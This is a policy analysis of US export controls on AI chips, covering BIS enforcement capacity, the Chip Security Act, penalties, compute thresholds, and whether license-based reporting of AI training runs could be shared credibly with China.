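BIS is small for the job. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the number has since risen to 25. BIS has said it completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023. The officers and the checks cover every kind of controlled export, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

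The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The money would pay for 290 new enforcement agents and raise the number of officers abroad to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Torres Trade Law reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. He was asking for money, but GAO's figures make his claim plausible.

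Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That could discourage agents from enforcing reporting duties, because an agent expected to bring in money would have good reason to pursue a $100 million smuggling case before a report filed three weeks late.

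Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

The Super Micro case suggests that the middle of the range is plausible. Prosecutors valued the chips at $2.5 billion, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At roughly $35,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that would be about 70,000 chips. The charges are unproven and may cover more than one year, but a single conspiracy of that size would equal half the median estimate for 2024.

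### The Chip Security Act

Because there are so few inspectors, many lawmakers want advanced chips to help report their own location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it doesn't require a tracker. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits of the buyer's site would also qualify, and objects that a company could hide the evidence before a scheduled audit. The Super Micro indictment lends some support to this objection. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) was stricter about technology and required a mechanism that "permits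 location verification" before the chips could leave the country. It would also have created a statutory duty for license holders to notify the government about the chips, though not about the models developers trained on them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks based on reply times, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. The software is optional, so the buyers most likely to smuggle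 chips have no reason to turn it on.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any added connection carries some risk, but a chip that only answers a timed message needs a much narrower connection than one that outsiders can monitor or switch off. A political objection may be harder to meet, since Chinese officials cited proposals for location tracking when they discouraged purchases of the H20.

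The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defense bill on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the prospects look good. The head of an advocacy group was slightly more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

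### Penalties for a breach

Finding a breach matters only if BIS then acts on it. ECRA and the regulations give the government several options:

| Measure | Who can face it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Anyone who willfully breaks the rules | A fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison |
| Civil penalty | Any violator, even without intent | A fine of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
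| Denial of export privileges | American or foreign violators | A ban on taking part in exports of controlled goods, and on others supplying them |
| Entity List | In practice, foreign parties that BIS considers a risk | Suppliers need a license, which BIS often refuses |
| Suspension or revocation | The holder of a license or other authorization | Loss of that authorization |

If the 1,000 H100s in Malaysia cost $30 million, breaching the license could bring a civil penalty of up to $60 million. The Entity List is less useful against an American AI developer because BIS uses it for foreign parties. BIS could issue a denial order against the developer, but that would also stop American and foreign companies from supplying it with controlled goods, which is a drastic response to a missing report.

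Prosecutors have had some success against smugglers. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department announced the pleas on December 8, the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The conduct was still a crime because the company had no license, but the timing probably made it harder to argue that the chips were too dangerous to sell.

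Large companies usually settle. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The payment was about 3 percent of its 2024 revenue, and the company continued exporting. Penalties have since been rising while the government has offered companies less training, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, and pending legislation could raise fines further. Kessler has called the penalties before this administration "anemic". Higher fines should deter deliberate evasion, but a company trying to meet a vaguely worded reporting duty also needs someone at BIS to explain what the duty requires.

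The most relevant precedent for punishing false reporting is the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had broken US export rules on Iran, and it promised to discipline the employees involved. BIS found that ZTE had lied about doing so, and in April 2018 it banned the company from buying American goods for seven years. ZTE shut down its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened on the company's behalf, and BIS lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine, new management and outside monitors. The case showed that BIS could cripple a company for a false report, but also that the company could negotiate an end to the ban with the president's help.

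### Losing an authorization without a breach

In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the VEU status that Samsung and SK Hynix had used to bring American chipmaking equipment into their factories in China. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but didn't accuse the two South Korean companies of breaking their conditions. It gave them until December 31 to prepare.

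BIS said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not to let them expand or upgrade their technology. At the end of the year, the United States approved both companies' equipment shipments for 2026. The approvals let the companies keep their factories running, but they now had to reapply each year.

When BIS revokes a license to punish a false report, other companies learn that they can protect themselves by reporting truthfully. But Samsung could have filed every report perfectly and still lost its status. A company that expects the same treatment may put less effort into compliance and more into lobbying, or look for suppliers that Washington can't cut off.

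Cadence faced both kinds of action within a few months. In May 2025 BIS required it and its competitors to get licenses to sell chip-design software to China, then dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Cadence pleaded guilty later that month. BIS had imposed and lifted the license requirement in step with the trade talks, whereas the fine was for something Cadence had done years earlier.

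The move to annual approvals does help the government, because BIS gets a new chance each year to ask for information, whereas VEU status had no expiry date. But BIS has not published a rule that timely reports will secure renewal, so the Korean companies have to guess what will count next year. Such a rule would have given them a strong reason to file the reports on time.

### Companies the government wants to succeed

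The threat is most believable against a small reseller, because few people in Washington care if it goes bankrupt. It is much less believable against Nvidia, because the administration depends on the company for American leadership in AI, and Nvidia's general counsel led a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China. Sources told CBS News that he spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

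In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned. President Trump had assured the board that Huang posed no risk to national security, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). At the time, the Justice and Commerce departments were investigating whether buyers of Nvidia's chips had illegally sent them on to China. There is no public proof that the president's support affected these investigations, which concerned the buyers. But an investigator who finds evidence pointing to Nvidia now knows that the president has vouched for its chief executive. Lawmakers are also asking whether officials mishandled the investigation of the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes.

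The same problem would arise with an AI developer. The government uses American models and wants them to beat Chinese ones, and investors have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the companies. A developer that knows this may treat a reporting deadline as flexible.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose, is the best evidence that the threat of enforcement is credible. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. A company on better terms with the administration might reasonably conclude that officials would raise a breach informally instead of issuing an order. The threat therefore depends on politics as well as on the breach, which makes it a weak basis for routine reporting.

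Penalties smaller than revocation would probably be more believable. BIS could fine a license holder a set amount for each week a report was late, and save revocation for lies and repeated failures. BIS can already impose civil penalties for breaking a license condition, so this wouldn't require a new law. It would still require a license, and the fine would have to fall on the company that has the information.

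## Which developers and which disclosures a license can reach

BIS can enforce a reporting condition only if someone in the chain needs a license. The largest American AI developers sell their models around the world, so they could lose a lot of business to an export restriction. But they can train and test those models in the United States without exporting anything, and that is the work a rival state would most want to know about.

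### Three American developers

A company would need no export license if it trained its models in Texas on chips bought in the United States, sold access only to Americans, and employed only citizens and permanent residents. It could then carry out the largest training run in history without having to tell BIS.

A developer that rents chips in the Gulf has a little more at stake. Suppose it pays Humain in Saudi Arabia $600 million a year for 20,000 GB300s, and similar capacity in Texas would cost $660 million. BIS could license Humain's chips on the condition that Humain report its tenants' training runs. If BIS refused the license, the developer would pay an extra $60 million a year and might wait months for space. It would accept the reporting duty if complying cost less than moving, and would otherwise move to Texas.

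The developer would probably not be the applicant. Under the diffusion rule, BIS told the owner of the chips to apply for VEU status, even though other companies might run the building or use the chips. BIS would therefore have to rely on Humain to get accurate answers from its tenant. If the developer rented from G42 in Abu Dhabi instead, BIS would have no license application to refuse, at least until G42's exemption expires in April 2027.

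A developer that serves its models abroad and employs foreign nationals has far more to lose from a license refusal. If it earns $30 billion a year and 40 percent comes from foreign customers, it would lose $12 billion a year and the work of its foreign engineers. But most of this leverage depends on the disputed claim that letting someone use a model is an export.

A model's answers may provide a firmer legal basis, because some of them could themselves be controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a developer is the exporter when its model gives such information to a foreign user, even if the user tricked the model. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. In at least one category, every model produced information that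 would probably count as controlled. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists than of how serious it is.

A developer can't check every user's nationality and every answer's legal status. The government could offer it a general authorization for its models' answers in return for reports on what the models can do. The offer would be attractive if the developer feared prosecution, but it may have little fear of that, because strict enforcement would cripple American AI products and send customers to Chinese competitors.

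Foreign employees pose a similar problem inside the company. Just Security points out that unreleased models may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards, so a foreign engineer could obtain controlled information from them. It recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. For an AI developer, these would include staff screening, audits and detailed logs of internal model use. If BIS made such a plan a condition of a deemed-export license, the developer would have to keep records that a rival might want to know about.

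Timing also limits what a license can do, because a developer may train a model and use it internally for months before any foreign customer sees it. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If BIS waited for Anthropic to ask to serve the November model abroad, it would learn of the training run after the run had ended. BIS could instead let a company serve its current model abroad only if the company promised to give notice of the next one.

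### Foreign developers and published weights

BIS has little influence over a developer in Paris that uses American chips, because suppliers can generally ship it advanced chips without a license to which BIS could attach conditions. The diffusion rule would have controlled some models that foreign companies trained on American chips, but BIS removed that control in November 2026.

Chinese developers can avoid the conditions on American chips by using Chinese processors. If a company builds its model entirely with Chinese technology, Washington has no export license to withhold. In an agreement between the United States and China, Beijing would have to take responsibility for those companies. Neither government could readily take responsibility for the developer in Paris.

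A developer could also escape a license requirement on its model by publishing the weights, because the EAR has an exception for widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Few companies, however, would give away a product worth billions of dollars to avoid filing reports.

A rival also needs American reports less when a model is published, because its own scientists can download the weights and test them. But it would still get no warning of the training run and wouldn't know how the developer had used the model before publishing it.

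### What a rival would want to know

A rival government would probably want notice of large training runs, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and prompt reports of security incidents. It would also want to know how developers use their models internally, because a company whose AI systems do much of its research could advance quickly without releasing anything.

The table compares the closest terms in the export bargains so far with a reporting rule that BIS proposed outside the export system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

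| Information | Closest term in an export bargain | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Reports twice a year on how customers used a data center abroad; permission for some runs abroad under the unenforced diffusion rule | Quarterly notice of runs planned in the next six months |
| Dangerous capabilities | Anthropic's promise to give government testers early access to some models | Results of the company's own tests |
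| Security incidents | Reports of stolen or missing chips; Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks and misuse | Security measures; incidents only if BIS asked about them |
| Internal use | None published | None unless BIS asked |

The terms in the middle column come from different bargains, and no developer has been subject to all of them. Only Anthropic's promises, which aren't known to be license conditions, concern dangerous capabilities.

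Test results would be relatively easy to share, because a developer could report that its model had passed a certain level on a biological weapons test without revealing the questions or the answers. Reports on internal use are harder to share because they can show competitors how to speed up their own research. For example, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

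A rival state has AI developers of its own, so an American company would have even more reason to withhold such evidence from it. Broad measures may be more acceptable to disclose. For example, Anthropic voluntarily published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

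In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more systematic version of the last measure. A company would log the chip-hours, model and type of work, such as research or internal use, for every job on its chips, but publish only the totals. In their example, a company racing ahead spends 66 percent of its computing power on making models more capable, while one that has agreed to slow down spends 20 percent. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

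This kind of report would suit a confidence-building measure because it reveals a company's priorities without revealing its methods. But the totals are informative only if they cover all of the company's chips, including those in Texas. A license for a Gulf data center would ordinarily cover only the chips there, so the company could hide work by moving it to another site.

### The reporting rule BIS proposed in 2024

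BIS based its 2024 proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defense. The proposed reporting duty would have applied to American companies and to anyone in the United States, including developers that trained and sold their models only domestically.

A company would have had to notify BIS if it planned, within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations or a very large computing cluster. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s working on 8-bit numbers. The process had several steps:

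1. The company emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October.
2. BIS replied with questions about the training run, the company's security, who held the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests.
3. The company had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify one.
4. A company with nothing more to report had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

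A developer planning an August run would therefore have had to report it by April 15. The tests BIS wanted reported included ones for whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

BIS estimated that the rule would affect at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had to report, that would average about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. This is a small burden for a company that spends billions on chips, though BIS counted only the paperwork, not the cost of a leak.

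BIS had already tried a version of this in January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. It collected answers, which shows that developers would respond to a direct legal demand without the offer of a license, though the answers may have been incomplete.

BIS's legal argument was that the government needed to know whether AI models were safe and reliable because military suppliers would build AI into their products. That reasoning justifies a survey of defense suppliers better than it justifies a promise to keep Beijing informed. The act also makes the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense.

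BIS never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025, and a Federal Register tracker still listed the rule as a proposal in early 2026 (BIS, 2024). The Defense Production Act didn't depend on that order, so another president could try again as long as Congress keeps the act's information powers in force.

California's SB 53 has since created another reporting duty that doesn't depend on exports. According to National Law Review, the law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and is strictest for those with revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency office and send it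 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These duties come closer to what a rival might want than any published license condition does, but the reports go to the state, and the federal government would need some arrangement to obtain them.

### Why compute thresholds miss models

BIS's 2024 proposal, California's law and the diffusion rule's control on model weights all used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The count also included the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

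A government that relied on this threshold would therefore have received no notice of most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. It might still have heard about the strongest ones. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have exceeded the limit. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient:

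3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26

If those guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with a training run at the threshold, and with slightly better methods it wouldn't have to report.

The threshold fails because developers keep getting more from each operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training took up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training computation, and more initial training usually meant a better model. Developers now also train models on material written by other models and use further training to improve their reasoning. A small model can learn from a larger model's answers, and the small model's operation count may leave out most of the computation that went into those answers.

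A model below the threshold can also pose risks unrelated to its size. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below 10^26 operations, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

Efficient training also shortens the warning time. The 50,000 H100s that would need about two months to reach the threshold could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in about 18 days. A developer could decide on the shorter run after one quarterly report and finish it long before the next.

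Lowering the threshold would catch more models. David Sacks objected that a limit of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers, and put leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened this comparison by showing that some leading models were much closer to the proposed limit than Sacks had suggested. But the concern about how many models the limit would catch is fair, since Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

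A government could manage that many notices if each one were short. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that governments should use training compute only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify them and which models deserve closer tests. This is a sensible use of an imperfect measure, but models that the filter misses would not get those tests, so a government would need another way to find them.

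One alternative is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

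A license condition could avoid some of these problems because BIS can write it for a single company. It could require the developer to report every training run above a modest size, along with any model that outperformed the developer's last release on agreed tests. BIS would have to revise those tests often, but it wouldn't need one threshold that worked for the whole industry.

### Legal limits on conditions

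Under ECRA, the government is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security, foreign policy and international obligations. Requiring a developer to report training runs on licensed chips in Saudi Arabia would be easy to defend, since the requirement concerns how the buyer uses the exported goods. Requiring the same developer to report how its staff use AI in Texas would be harder to justify, because that work has little to do with the exported chips.

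The government could reply that both reports serve foreign policy, but that might not be enough. The act's purposes explain why the government may restrict an export, but they don't clearly allow it to use an export as leverage over everything else a company does.

A company would find it difficult to challenge a condition in court, because the U.S. Code's *§4821 Administrative Procedure* exempts most decisions under ECRA from the usual rules on judicial review. A developer therefore can't bring the ordinary claim that a condition is arbitrary or that BIS ignored the evidence.

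Developers can still bring some claims in court despite ECRA's exemption. The export law that preceded ECRA had a similar exemption, and *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*, by Pinkert and Blanford, examined how courts reviewed decisions under that law. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court was still willing to decide whether the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory powers. Courts also generally hear constitutional claims unless Congress has very clearly ruled them out. A developer could therefore argue that BIS has no power over training in Texas, or that a license condition violates the developer's right to free speech.

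The free-speech argument against requiring a confidential report of facts is fairly weak, since companies already have to give the government tax returns and accident reports. The argument is stronger if the government demands opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. BIS could more easily defend asking for a test score than asking a developer to explain whether it considers its model a danger to society.

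Constitutional limits also apply to BIS's license conditions, even though applying for a license is voluntary. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have refused them. In a 2013 case about AIDS funding, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that certain recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It distinguished conditions that define what a government program pays for from those that try to control speech outside the program. By analogy, requiring a report on the licensed chips would be safer than making a demand about a developer's unrelated work, where BIS's statutory argument is also weakest.

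Developers could also object that the reports contain trade secrets, which the Constitution protects as property. The best precedent for BIS is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which involved companies that had to submit research data to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that a company that submits trade secrets in exchange for a registration, knowing how the government may use them, generally can't claim that the government has taken its property. A clearly written license condition could rest on the same reasoning. But in a 2015 case about raisins, the court said that selling produce across state lines was not a special benefit the government could withhold to make sellers give up their property rights. A developer might say the same about selling abroad, although courts have long given the government much more freedom to restrict foreign trade than domestic trade.

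## Whether a license-based duty can be promised to a rival state

Suppose a future export license requires an American developer to report its planned large training runs to BIS every quarter. The US government could then offer to share those reports with China. The offer would work only if the duty lasts, the government is allowed to share the reports, Chinese officials have reason to believe them, and China can offer something equivalent.

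### Whether the duty lasts

Washington could base the developer's duty on a license, a regulation, a statute or a treaty.

| Basis | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| License condition | BIS | At once, without notice |
| Regulation | BIS, or a president who stops enforcement | Days or weeks |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president | Usually months or years |
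| Treaty | In practice, the president alone | Often six months after giving notice |

ECRA requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but the diffusion rule showed that BIS can end a regulation in practice with a press release, long before repealing it.

Better relations could also end the reports, because a license's conditions lapse if Washington drops the license requirement, as it did for G42 in July 2026.

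A statute is harder to repeal, but Congress can let one expire. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed more than once, and presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until the Export Control Reform Act replaced it in 2018. A president can also decline to enforce a law.

A country can leave a treaty fairly quickly, even though making one is slow. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. But President George W. Bush needed only to give six months' notice, in December 2001, to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and President Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles the same way in 2019.

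Any American president could therefore stop the notices, and Beijing could object on that ground. But each quarterly notice would be useful when it arrived, even if the next president canceled the arrangement, and a four-year license would cover 16 of them. A modest exchange can also outlast a more ambitious one. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep sending missile launch notices under a 1988 agreement.

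But the comparison with missile notices makes the license look more reliable than it is. Both governments wanted the missile notices to continue, and the notices did not depend on a company. An AI developer may want its duty to end and can lobby for that every year. A statute binding the developer, combined with an agreement between the two governments, would give Beijing more reason to expect the next notice. The license would then serve mainly as a trial while Congress considered the statute.

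### Whether the government may pass the report on

ECRA's confidentiality provision, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, covers nearly everything a company gives BIS, including license applications and required reports. BIS must withhold this information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The provision has separate terms for other parts of the US government:

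- Congressional committees can obtain the information, as with the H200 approvals, but can't disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.
- GAO can get the information too, but may disclose confidential material only to Congress.
- Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange what they need for enforcement, and other federal agencies may receive information case by case.

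No clause in the provision mentions foreign governments. The provision bans "public disclosure", and a confidential diplomatic note isn't public. A developer could argue that Congress listed the permitted recipients and did not include the Chinese government. If a court agreed, the Secretary could still allow the note by finding that sending it was in the national interest. The provision also protects information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement", which suggests Congress expected the U.S. government to furnish some.

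An official would probably still want the Secretary's finding in writing, because a separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal employees from revealing business secrets without legal authority.

ECRA therefore seems to let the government share a developer's report, but it does not require sharing. For chemical weapons, Congress did require it. Under *22 USC 6744*, the government must give companies' confidential information to the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate or to other member states, which include Russia and China, when the Convention calls for it.

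The chemical weapons law also protects companies' confidential business information. An official who willfully discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to five years. If the government considers releasing it to be in the national interest, it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections first. According to BIS's *§ 718.3*, the law's protections for confidential business information don't cover advance notices of trade in the most tightly controlled chemicals.

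The export rules contain a closer precedent. Under BIS's Part 743, exporters report twice a year on certain sensitive goods shipped without individual licenses to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Export Administration introduced these reports in 1998 when it adopted the arrangement's control list. An exporter gives the type of item, the number of units and the country of destination, but doesn't have to name the buyer.

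For conventional arms, BIS doesn't need a separate report because it takes the quantity and receiving country from filings exporters already make. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exchange such figures every six months. BIS's list of members includes Russia but not China. The United States has therefore built a system for passing facts about private companies' exports to a group that includes a rival.

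A developer could reply that a plan to train a model next summer reveals far more than a count of rifles already shipped. A Chinese laboratory that learned the date and size of the run could time its own release to compete. But the notice could leave out most of what competitors could use. It might state only that one American developer plans a run in a given size range between July and September. That would still warn Beijing, though Chinese analysts could often guess which developer it was because so few work at the frontier.

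### Why Beijing might doubt the notice

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can make a promise believable by arranging to lose something if they break it. The political scientist James Fearon later distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, by ensuring that it would suffer for backing down later, or sink costs, by taking an expensive step at the outset that a bluffer would avoid.

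A license condition binds the developer but not the government. BIS could privately waive the condition without Beijing knowing, and the government would spend very little to set it up. By either of Fearon's tests, tying hands or sinking costs, the condition alone is a weak signal to China.

Fearon also argued that states often have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Chinese officials have to allow for the possibility that Washington might hide a training run to protect a lead, or exaggerate one to discourage Chinese investment.

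Given the purpose of the export controls, a Chinese official could also reasonably suspect that any notice from this system was meant to slow China down. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Bessent has since led the AI talks with Beijing, while his department helped direct the November rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips.

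Governments have exchanged truthful notices while preparing to fight each other. The 1988 agreement covered missiles that its two signatories had aimed at each other. Each side still preferred to give notice, because a test launch mistaken for an attack could have started a nuclear war.

The main difference is that training runs are much harder to see than launches. Both sides could watch for launches with radar and satellites, so a false notice risked quick exposure. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing.

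A rough calculation shows how much depends on trust. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that American developers will start a large run this quarter, and no notice arrives. If it believes the system misses or hides one run in ten, the chance that a run is under way falls to:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 13 percent

If the rival state believes the system misses half of all runs, its estimate falls only to 43 percent. If it thinks Washington would hide every run, the missing notice gives it no information, and its estimate stays at 60 percent.

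Washington could make its notices more believable by publishing how many it sent each quarter. A false count would also mislead Congress and American developers, and some of them might expose it. The quarterly schedule would help too. Schelling pointed out that two parties can divide a large promise into small steps, so that neither risks much at a time and both gain from preserving the relationship. Beijing could check the early notices against the models that American companies later released. Building a useful record would take perhaps two years of accurate notices, but a government planning one important deception might be honest until then.

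Technical checks could reduce the need for trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a record of what its chips have done. A verifier reruns some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

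That would be much stronger evidence than a diplomatic note, but it requires a building that both governments believe the other has not bugged. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" and conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research. They think physical inspections can often substitute for the technology that doesn't exist yet. BIS could require a foreign operator to accept Chinese inspectors as a license condition, but it is hard to imagine an American administration today doing so, or demanding the same of a domestic developer.

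### What China could offer in return

Like ECRA, China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technology and services as well as goods, lets the government require licenses, and reaches transfers from Chinese companies to foreigners. Beijing has also used a separate list of restricted technologies to control AI software. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, it added recommendation algorithms to that list, so a sale that included the algorithm would have needed Beijing's approval.

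A Chinese license would have the same gap as an American one, because a developer that trains a model in China exports nothing. But Beijing needs licenses less. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the AI can influence public opinion. Regulators can also ask these companies about the source, size and type of their training data.

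Those rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't require notice of a training run. The government could presumably get notice anyway by asking, since officials who could tell Alibaba and DeepSeek how many H200s to buy could also tell them to report their plans.

The American objection is that although this power makes China's reports easy to collect, it also makes them hard to trust. If Beijing told a developer to keep a training run secret, the developer could hardly sue, and Chinese newspapers would be unlikely to report it. Washington would have to depend on intelligence, public model releases and whatever access Beijing allowed.

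China could answer that the United States would be asking for the same trust. Identical duties would also probably oblige Washington to disclose far more than it received. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies and attributed only 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China. Even allowing for rented and smuggled chips, American developers probably plan many more large runs than Chinese developers do. Each Chinese notice might be more valuable to Washington, though, because Washington knows less about Chinese AI.

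American export controls also give Chinese developers a reason to lie. A company that trained a model on smuggled H100s would have to report the run to Beijing, which would then have to tell Washington. The U.S. Code requires officials who help administer export controls to pass on information relevant to enforcement. An American official who received an honest notice from China might therefore be legally bound to send it to the smuggling investigators.

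The two governments could try to avoid this problem by leaving the type and source of the chips out of the notice. But BIS could still estimate roughly how many chips the developer has from the size and month of a run, and compare that with the number it has licensed. Congress could instead forbid the use of these notices in enforcement. Washington would be giving up something valuable, which is why Beijing might find the promise convincing.

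China might also back the exchange with rare earth exports instead of information. In 2025, it restricted exports of these metals, which many electronic products need, in response to American tariffs. The White House was still trying to restore normal supply in September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Each country therefore controls exports the other wants, and each could threaten to withhold them if the notices stopped. But a dispute over soybeans or steel could then disrupt the AI notices as well.

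### One quarterly notice, from the developer to Beijing

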